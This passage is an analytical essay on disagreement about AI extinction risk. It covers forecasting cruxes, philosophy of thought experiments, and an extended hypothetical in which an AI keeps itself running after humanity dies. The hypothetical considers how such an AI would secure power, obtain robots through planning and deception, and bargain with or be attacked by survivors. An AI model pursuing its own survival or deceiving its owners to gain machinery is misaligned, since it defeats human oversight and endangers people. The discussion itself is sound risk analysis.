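The reduction is only 5 per cent partly for arithmetical reasons. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't coherently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate above 1 per cent. Much could also happen between 2030 and 2100 that no early sign reveals. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would reduce their disagreement much, because if there were one, they would already disagree less. This doesn't follow logically, since two people could disagree enormously about one event and agree about everything that followed from it, but such pairs may be rare in practice.

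The questions also look more useful when each participant's best one is considered separately. That question was worth at least 5 per cent of what they would learn from a perfect oracle for at least half the concerned group, and more than 9 per cent for at least half the sceptics. But people had different best questions, so one shared investigation couldn't cover them all. The researchers knew of no earlier debate in which AI questions had been measured this way, so they had little to compare the figures with.

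Asking people about their cruxes does seem to produce better questions. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, including 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and asked each for events that would change their estimate of the risk of AI-related extinction. Eight superforecasters then made forecasts on some of the resulting questions. On average, these questions were nine times as informative as the AI questions that attracted the most activity on two forecasting platforms. This result doesn't show whether the answers would reconcile anyone.

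The organisers of the 2023 project also never asked for forecasts that assumed several of the events together, so the results don't show how the cruxes would interact. Two surprises together, such as an AI that replicates itself and another that writes and releases new AI software, might move a sceptic much further than either would alone. Adding up the effects measured in separate questions would miss this, and would count the same evidence twice where the events tend to occur together.

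### What they turned out to disagree about

The two groups nearly agreed on the premise people argue over most. The median sceptic thought there was a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics expected a long tail of jobs that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the AI widely. These expectations resemble Lee's doubts about self-sufficiency.

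The organisers also asked about a less extreme outcome, which works like an isolating case. Many sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely hard. If that were their main objection, they should have been nearly as worried as the other side about AI killing most people. The median sceptic gave a 1 per cent chance of AI causing the deaths of more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, ten times the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe, but the median concerned participant gave 32 per cent. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore contributed to the sceptics' doubts about existential catastrophe but explained only a small part of the disagreement.

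Extending the period to a thousand years brought the two groups' estimates much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of a set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics gave 30 per cent. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median date by which the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

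This is less agreement than it first appears. People can reach similar totals for different reasons, as Wallace and the engineer did, and these totals combine extinction with much milder outcomes. The medians for extinction that AI causes deliberately before 2100 were still 12 per cent and 0.02 per cent. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also found the question about displacement hard to interpret, because it might include a future in which people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well.

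Different habits of thought underlay these forecasts. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. An imagined case can reveal that two people rely on different starting points, but it can't settle which is better, and no event due by 2030 bears directly on that question.

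### What later events can settle

Most of the project's questions will resolve in 2030. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve as yes early, but it can't resolve as no until the deadline has passed. A no should bring Blake and Yael closer, but it can't come before the end of 2030, while an earlier yes would drive them apart. To find out whether forecasts move as the participants predicted, someone will have to ask the same 22 people again.

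Even then they may disagree about whether a condition has been met. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader pointed out that a version of one criterion for the strongest crux was much harder than the others for advanced models, which run on specialised hardware. The reader thought it would take a team of human engineers. Blake and Yael could therefore look at the same test results in 2030 and reach different verdicts on the crux.

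One forecasting question that was not on the list of cruxes has already been resolved. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late, but the experts' was closer, which is mild evidence for listening to them about the pace of progress. We can infer little from this about extinction risk, because the two groups in 2023 disagreed widely about that risk even though they agreed about AI's abilities in 2100.

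Later surveys don't show whether the gap has closed, because their questions are different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert forecast of 10 per cent for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, assuming that AI advances rapidly by 2030. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. This forecast isn't comparable with either the 20 per cent or the 0.12 per cent from 2023.

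### Whether working together helps

In other fields, adversarial collaborations sometimes change minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. Ten reported that someone had updated their beliefs, seven said nobody had, and twelve said it was complicated. Several of those twelve said they had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held, which is useful even if neither side gave up its theory.

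These scholars could design an experiment together and see the result, whereas the AI forecasters mostly had to wait for evidence. The survey also relies on self-reported changes of mind, and Philip Tetlock is an author of both this study and the AI project. Still, the figure of a third is a reason not to expect a shared method to produce agreement, even where evidence is easier to get.

None of these studies separates the effect of searching for a double crux from the effects of everything else the participants did. The AI forecasters also read background material, attended talks by experts and followed the news about GPT-4 while they looked for cruxes. A researcher could isolate the effect of the search by randomly assigning pairs to look for a double crux or to argue as they normally would, with the same reading and the same amount of time. Some of the questions should have known answers,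 because two people can converge on a mistake.

Jiang (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, made a roughly similar comparison with AI models instead of people. The models either argued against each other in an ordinary debate or worked together to resolve their disagreement. Less expert models then judged which answer was right, and were correct 62.1 per cent of the time after collaboration and 49.2 per cent after debate. The result favours collaboration for informing a third party, but Blake and Yael had no such judge and had opinions of their own to defend.

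## When do simplified cases mislead, and how can their results be carried back to realistic conditions?

Two people who accept every stipulation and reason carefully from it still learn only what they think about an imaginary world. Someone who agrees that AI could keep going in Byrnes's empty world may then assume that it could do so in a crowded one. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about this step from imagined cases to real ones, because they often judge an invented action and then apply the verdict to a real one. Most of their objections were about ethics but also apply to the case of an AI with a solar panel and two robots.

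### Factors that depend on one another

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels imagined two men. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy unconscious under the water, and lets him die. The cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets someone die, yet Jones seems just as bad. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Kagan (1988) criticized this way of arguing in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he pointed out that it assumes a factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This would follow if an act's moral status were the sum of each factor's separate contribution. But Kagan asked why the factors should add rather than, say, multiply. If they multiply, one factor makes no difference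 whenever another is zero.

Kagan also noted that someone could describe a second pair of cases, again differing only in killing and letting die, in which the killing seems far worse. If each pair supported a general conclusion, killing would be both worse and not worse than letting die. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill presents such pairs and infers that at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken. Kagan's argument also allows that both intuitions are right about their own cases and that the mistake lies in generalising from them.

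Factual questions have the same structure. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, notes that a knife is much more useful with a fork, and that mediocre footballers who coordinate well can beat a team of brilliant individualists. The chip, panel and robots in Byrnes's story are like the knife and fork. The chip stops without the panel, and only the robots can mend the panel, so it makes no sense to ask how much the panel contributes by itself.

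The effect of an AI's speed depends in the same way on whether anyone is alive to interfere. These invented figures give the chance that an AI secures its own survival:

| | Fast AI | Slow AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is dead | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Everyone is alive | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

Speed matters more than almost anything else in the populated world, as the commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* said, but someone who tested its importance only in the empty world would conclude that it hardly matters.

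Killing everyone in the story also removes both a threat to the AI and a source of support, since people could switch it off but also run its power stations. An AI that fails in the empty world might therefore do better with people around, and one that succeeds there might do worse.

The formula that splits a total risk between worlds where a premise is true and worlds where it is false doesn't rely on this fallacy, since it holds however the premise affects the risk. But Ben would commit the fallacy if he estimated the risk for a world where AI is self-sufficient and nobody can resist it, then used that figure for every world where AI is self-sufficient.

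### Details that nobody mentioned

Jonathan Dancy raised a more general doubt in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985). He asks whether a real case must get the same verdict as an imaginary one if it shares every feature that explained that verdict, whatever else is different. He thinks it is hopeless to extract a principle from the imaginary case and apply it to the real one. An imaginary case takes a few sentences to describe, but a real one has endless further detail, some of which may change the verdict.

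Dancy is a particularist, meaning he thinks there are few or no true moral principles. According to *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, he holds that a feature that matters in an imaginary case need not be equally important in an actual one, and that the imaginary case can only provide "reminders" of what may matter.

Dancy's doubt is a serious problem for the case of painless extinction. A person who thinks such an extinction wouldn't be so bad has judged deaths without fear, grief or a killer, and any real extinction would probably include all three. The doubt is weaker against Byrnes's story, which is about engineering. Physics gives us reason to expect that a solar cell will produce as much electricity after everyone has died as it did before. If Dancy is right, ethics gives us no equally good reason to expect a moral judgment to hold when the circumstances change.

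Missing details can still change an answer about engineering. Byrnes didn't say whether the robots could open a locked door, how far they would have to walk to the next graphics card, or whether anyone had left a cooker on. A fire could destroy the AI's only chip in the first week, with nobody there to put it out. The case is a useful reminder to look for the maintenance workers in other takeover stories, but readers will still have to work out from the details of each story what happens when the workers are gone.

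### How strange a case can be

Another philosopher, Jakob Elster, asked in 2011 how outlandish an imaginary case can be. One objection to outlandish cases is that moral principles are meant to guide action in this world, so it doesn't matter if they give odd results in a very different one. Another is that people's judgements about worlds so far from their experience are unreliable. Elster takes both objections seriously but doesn't think they rule out every outlandish case.

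In a passage from his 2013 book quoted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett writes that the usefulness of a thought experiment is "inversely proportional to the size of its departures from reality". He accepted that Galileo could ignore friction, but had no patience with questions such as whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if the offspring matched a shark atom for atom. *Experiment THIS!* reports that Parfit instead distinguished "deeply impossible" cases, which break the laws of nature, from cases that are "merely technically impossible".

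A story that begins with the sudden death of eight billion people can be useful, although it looks like a poor case by either standard, especially if a miracle causes the deaths. Only the beginning is strange, and the two people then have to reason about ordinary solar cells, dust and car batteries. A story about an AI that can rearrange atoms at will might leave everyone alive and so seem closer to reality, but it would be useless for deciding whether AI needs people, since the AI's impossible ability settles the question.

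Where a case is strange therefore matters more than how strange it is. *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011) reaches the compatible conclusion that a thought experiment's legitimacy depends less on how possible the case is than on whether the argument around it is logically sound and accounts for how much practical problems depend on circumstances.

### Leaving something out and stating it falsely

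The philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki distinguishes leaving a factor out of a model from making a false statement about it. *Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan 2019), a study of how economists make simple models usable, describes a similar contrast in recent philosophy of science. An abstraction gives a true description that omits some features of the world. An idealisation, in this narrow sense, describes something as different from what the modeller knows or believes it to be.

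Byrnes left fires out of his story and falsely stated that everybody was dead. The false statement is easier to deal with than the omission, because both people can see it and ask what would happen if it were corrected. An omission is harder to notice, and each person may fill the gap without telling the other.

Some false assumptions are harmless because correcting them would hardly change the result. One example is Byrnes's assumption that a single solar panel can power the AI. A graphics card that draws 300 watts day and night uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day, while a 400-watt panel that gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun produces 1.6. The AI therefore needs about five panels and a battery, but a robot that can find one panel can probably find five, so the argument still holds.

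In simple physics problems, scientists can calculate the error that an idealisation introduces. Knuuttila and Morgan cite the philosopher Lawrence Sklar, who calls an idealisation controllable when scientists can use theory to work out how far the real result will differ from the idealised one. Nobody has such a theory for the thought experiment in which an AI as able as von Neumann runs on a single chip. If the AI would really need a thousand chips or a million, the thought experiment gives no way to estimate how much harder survival becomes.

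### Conclusions that don't follow

Sometimes a stipulation removes the hard part of a problem, and people then talk as if they had solved it. In the familiar ticking bomb case, the police hold a man who knows where a bomb is and will tell them if they torture him. Many people conclude that torture would be right, and some take this as an argument against banning it. But police deciding whether to torture someone usually don't know that they have the right man, that the bomb exists or that he will tell the truth. *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases* (2012) argues that the scenario has no force as a counterexample to policies against torture, although such cases still have an important role in ethical debate.

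Inferring "AI could get rid of us" from "AI could manage without us" is the same mistake, because the dropping-dead case leaves out the conflict with people.

A stipulation can also grant an ability that was itself in dispute. If Cotra stipulates a hundred million durable robots, and Lee agrees that AI could then run a chip industry, their disagreement isn't settled, because he doubts that such robots will exist soon. The exchange would still be useful if both used it to find out what else he doubts. To check for this problem, each person can mark any stipulation that they would reject as a forecast for the same reason that they reject the conclusion. If someone marks one, their agreement within the case can't count as a concession.

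People also report a result about possibility as if it were about likelihood or speed. Suppose the AI in the empty world can salvage 100 million chips, half of those still working fail every ten years, and it needs at least 1,000 to keep its repairs going. The number of working chips can halve about 16.6 times before it falls below 1,000, so the AI has about 166 years to start making new ones. Starting with a billion chips would add only 33 years. If steady production is 300 years away, which was the commenter's lowest estimate, the AI dies out. But if half the chips fail every twenty years, it has 332 years, which is just enough time.

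These figures are invented, and real chips wouldn't fail at such a steady rate. But two people could agree about everything else in the story, including that the AI could rebuild industry in principle, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how long a chip lasts.

### Refusing the hypothetical

Dawkins (1982) argues in *The extended phenotype* that thought experiments "are not supposed to be realistic" and exist to clarify our thinking about reality. People often object anyway that the scenario would never happen. A physics student who refuses to ignore friction will never find out what gravity does by itself. Similarly, someone who objects that eight billion people wouldn't all die at noon is right, but the objection doesn't show whether they think AI needs people.

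A distinction from social science helps show when realism matters. An experiment has internal validity if it shows what caused the result among the people who took part, and external validity if the result also holds elsewhere. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) applies these terms to imaginary cases and accepts that they can lack either kind of validity, but argues that this doesn't discredit the method. The objection that people would never all die at once concerns external validity. It becomes relevant when somebody uses the case to draw a conclusion about the real world. Until then, the listener can answer the question without committing to any such conclusion.

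People are sometimes right to refuse to answer a thought experiment. Its stipulations may contradict each other, for example if an AI needs people for every repair but also runs for centuries after they have died. Or the question may be impossible to answer. Someone asked what a superintelligence would do in its first hour alone can fairly say they have no idea, and making up an answer to be polite would make the disagreement harder to find.

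A listener should also refuse when the speaker wants a decision but has stipulated a certainty that no one making the decision would have. Suppose the speaker tells a minister that a certain AI is definitely aligned, then asks whether it should control the power grid. Saying yes would be reasonable within the case, but someone could easily cite that answer later to support handing over the grid to a real system that nobody can vouch for. The minister can avoid this by adding that the answer doesn't apply to any existing AI, and should decline to answer if the speaker won't accept that qualification.

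In all these situations it helps to say which stipulation is the problem and suggest a replacement. Someone who says "I can't say what a superintelligence would do, but ask me about an AI as good as a team of engineers" keeps the conversation going instead of ending it with "that's unrealistic."

### Dennett's knobs

Dennett called thought experiments "intuition pumps" because they are stories that lead an audience to a strong intuition. In *Daniel Dennett*, a filmed introduction to the idea, he passes on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's advice to vary the details of a thought experiment and see what happens, as one would turn a gadget's knobs to find out what it does. If a small change makes the intuition disappear, the story may have worked only because the audience wasn't thinking clearly about some part of it. Dennett called such stories "boom crutches" because they explode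 in the user's face.

His favourite example was the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for answering messages in Chinese. His answers are good, but he understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Hofstadter and Dennett found at least five features of the scenario that could be varied, including the system's size, speed and material. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes their rule that we should mistrust the conclusion if the oversimplifications produce the intuition, rather than merely keeping irrelevant complications out of the way.

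Even a small change in wording can affect readers' intuitions about a thought experiment. Searle had written of "bits of paper", which Hofstadter thought made readers underestimate the size of the program by many orders of magnitude. Hofstadter's commentary misquoted the phrase as "a few slips", and Searle protested that this completely misrepresented his argument. Dennett replied that if such a tiny change can determine whether a thought experiment works, its readers ought to know that.

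The case of everyone dropping dead has plenty of knobs:

| Setting | Easier for the AI | Harder for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 10,000 | One, with nothing to mend it |
| Hardware the AI needs | One chip | 10,000 linked chips |
| Ability | Far beyond any person | An average electrician |
| Notice of the deaths | Ten years to collect spare parts | None |
| Place and season | A desert in summer | The far north in winter |

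Dennett distrusted thought experiments whose conclusions depend on one detail. Such a detail can help two people find a crux if each says at what point their answer changes. Suppose one stops believing the AI would survive if it needs more than a hundred chips, and the other only if it needs more than a million. They have found a disagreement that was hidden in the original story, probably about how quickly two robots can connect new hardware. If both change their minds at about the same number, they don't need to discuss that detail further.

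Someone who varied only the AI's ability would find that even a much less capable AI might succeed, and might conclude that the story was robust. They would have missed that changing the hardware weakens the story more.

### Restoring one condition at a time

Turning the knobs tests the imagined case itself. To carry its result back to the real world, two people can restore the missing conditions one by one. They first write down a question and answer it for the simplified case, preferably with a number. Then they restore a single condition, keep everything else as it was, and answer again without seeing each other's answers. The first condition at which their answers clearly differ is the next candidate crux. They should agree beforehand on how large a difference counts, since a gap of a few points may only reflect their mood.

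Eva and Finn, who are invented, ask how likely the AI in Byrnes's story is to still be running in a hundred years, on hardware it controls. They decide to ignore any gap smaller than 20 percentage points.

| Conditions restored so far | Eva | Finn | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| The AI needs a data centre | 65% | 55% | 10 |
| A war killed everyone and damaged infrastructure | 50% | 40% | 10 |
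| 800,000 people survived | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| The AI had to get its own robots | 35% | 5% | 30 |

The AI now needs a data centre with 10,000 graphics cards at 300 watts each, which draw 3 megawatts before cooling. To run day and night, it needs about 45,000 panels of the size described earlier and a very large battery. Installing the panels would take more than six years if its two robots could fit 20 a day between them, but the grid would fail within days and the AI would stop.

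The AI would have to find an existing solar farm and connect to it before the supply failed, or run a smaller version of itself on a few chips to do the work while the rest were off. Eva thinks the second option is likely to work. Finn is less sure, and both lower their estimates. Their estimates are still less than 20 points apart, so they move on, but they have learned that the answer depends heavily on what is near the data centre.

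**Damage to infrastructure.** A war has now destroyed many power lines, warehouses and chip factories. This would barely have affected the AI in the original case, which ran on one chip and needed only a house with a solar panel on the roof. The damage matters more now because the AI needs thousands of panels and working cables. Eva and Finn each lower their estimates by about the same amount.

**Survivors.** Now one person in ten thousand has survived. Eva's estimate rises to 60 per cent because she expects the AI to offer some of the survivors food and medicine in exchange for repairing its power supply. Finn's falls to 15 per cent because he expects them to find the data centre and destroy it. Their candidate crux is now how the survivors would affect the AI, rather than anything about robots or electricity. They could divide it further with two more isolating cases. In the first, the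 survivors are willing to work for the AI and can't harm it. In the second, they can harm it but will never work for it. If Eva and Finn agree in both cases, they disagree only about whether the survivors would work for the AI or attack it.

Byrnes simply gave the AI two robots. A real AI would have to buy them, hijack them or persuade somebody to hand them over, probably before the war and without anyone stopping it. Eva and Finn both consider this difficult, so they lower their estimates, and the gap between them shrinks to 30 points, partly because Finn's estimate can't fall much further. Eva's estimate rises from four times his to seven times his, so it would be a mistake to say that they have moved closer together.

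### Conditions that can't be restored separately

Eva and Finn would have reached a different result if they had restored the survivors first. An AI on one chip can hide in a cellar, so Eva might have stayed at 80 per cent and Finn dropped only to 70. If they had then given the AI a data centre and their estimates had changed to 70 and 20, they would have named the data centre as their crux. But neither condition alone explains their disagreement, which is about what survivors would do to an AI that is too big to hide. They can see this only when both conditions are present.

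This is the additive fallacy again, and it limits any procedure that takes one step at a time. Once two people find a condition that separates them, they should try it alone and then paired with each of the others. Four conditions have 16 possible combinations, which is too many for most conversations. Trying each condition alone and then each pair takes ten cases, and Eva and Finn have already answered two of them. They could still miss an effect that appears only when three conditions occur together.

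Knuuttila and Morgan argue that scientists often start with something simple, so there may be no complete original to restore by adding details back. Philosophers have often assumed instead that scientists start with the full complexity of the world, simplify it, and can later reverse the simplification. Byrnes seems to have started with a chip, a panel and robots, rather than describing the whole world and deleting most of it. No list exists of everything he left out, so both parties should write one, because each will think of things the other has missed.

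Knuuttila and Morgan use a classification by the economist Marcel Boumans to show how much such a list could contain. A modeller assumes that some influential factors are absent, that others are too weak to matter, and that others are present but never change. In the empty world, the survivors are absent. Rust, dust and loose cables seem too weak to matter, and the sunlight and the robots' skill stay the same from year to year.

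Weak factors can add up. If fifty minor problems each have a 1 per cent chance of stopping the AI in its first year, and they are independent, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting through the year (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). A story that left out all fifty would still seem reasonable. But a clever AI would prevent many of these problems, and a sceptic could make any project look doomed by listing enough of them, so each one needs its own reason for being included.

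Restoring an absent factor can also change the parts of the model that were already there, which Knuuttila and Morgan call "recomposing". For example, if an AI collected two robots before a war without anyone objecting, it must have been good at planning and deception, or its owners must have trusted it with machinery. Either way, it isn't quite the AI that Eva and Finn had been discussing. They can no longer say they have changed only one thing, and they may also have slipped from supposing that the AI has robots to asking what kind of AI would have acquired them.

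Some idealisations are hard to remove because the simplified concept has no obvious realistic counterpart. The economist Frank Knight gave his imaginary "economic man" perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. He later said that this man was really a slot machine with no intelligence, so a more realistic version would need the ability to reason, as well as less knowledge and foresight. Eva and Finn face a similar difficulty when they put people back into the empty world. They can easily stipulate that 800,000 people survived, but to work out the consequences they need a view about how frightened people organise themselves, which is at least as hard as the question about solar panels.

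Eva and Finn would also have to specify what "as clever as von Neumann" means. Von Neumann was a mathematician, so they would have to decide whether the AI is also good at soldering.

A version that is realistic for one place may not be realistic for another. Knuuttila and Morgan mention experiments on reducing poverty that succeed in one location but often do less well elsewhere. Similarly, a data centre beside a hydroelectric dam might keep its power much longer than one that depends on coal deliveries. Eva and Finn might therefore agree about one site and disagree about the other, so no single answer applies to all data centres.

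Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, goes further and disputes that a model can be divided into accurate parts, which produce its results, and inaccurate parts, which distort only what is irrelevant. If thought experiments can't be divided this way, Eva and Finn would have to defend their story as a whole. They couldn't defend a result by saying that the miracle at the start was false but harmless and everything after it was sound.

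Chua and Luo (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, are more hopeful. They argue that physicists have successfully checked their idealisations without the full reversal that philosophers demand. They identify at least three kinds of check, which work within a model, between models, and by measurement. Each has a rough equivalent for the empty world. Varying the details of the scenario, as Dennett suggests, is a check within one case. Eva and Finn could check between cases by comparing their answers with what they think about Lee's vanished chip workers. Someone who expects billions of capable people to need decades to restart the chip factories should explain why an AI with two robots would be quicker.

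Measurement is the most convincing of the three and the least used. A company could run a small solar-powered data centre for a year, let nobody in, and allow an AI to make repairs only through a pair of remotely operated robots. This would help answer Byrnes's question about what exactly would break in weeks or months, though it wouldn't test claims about survivors or chip factories.
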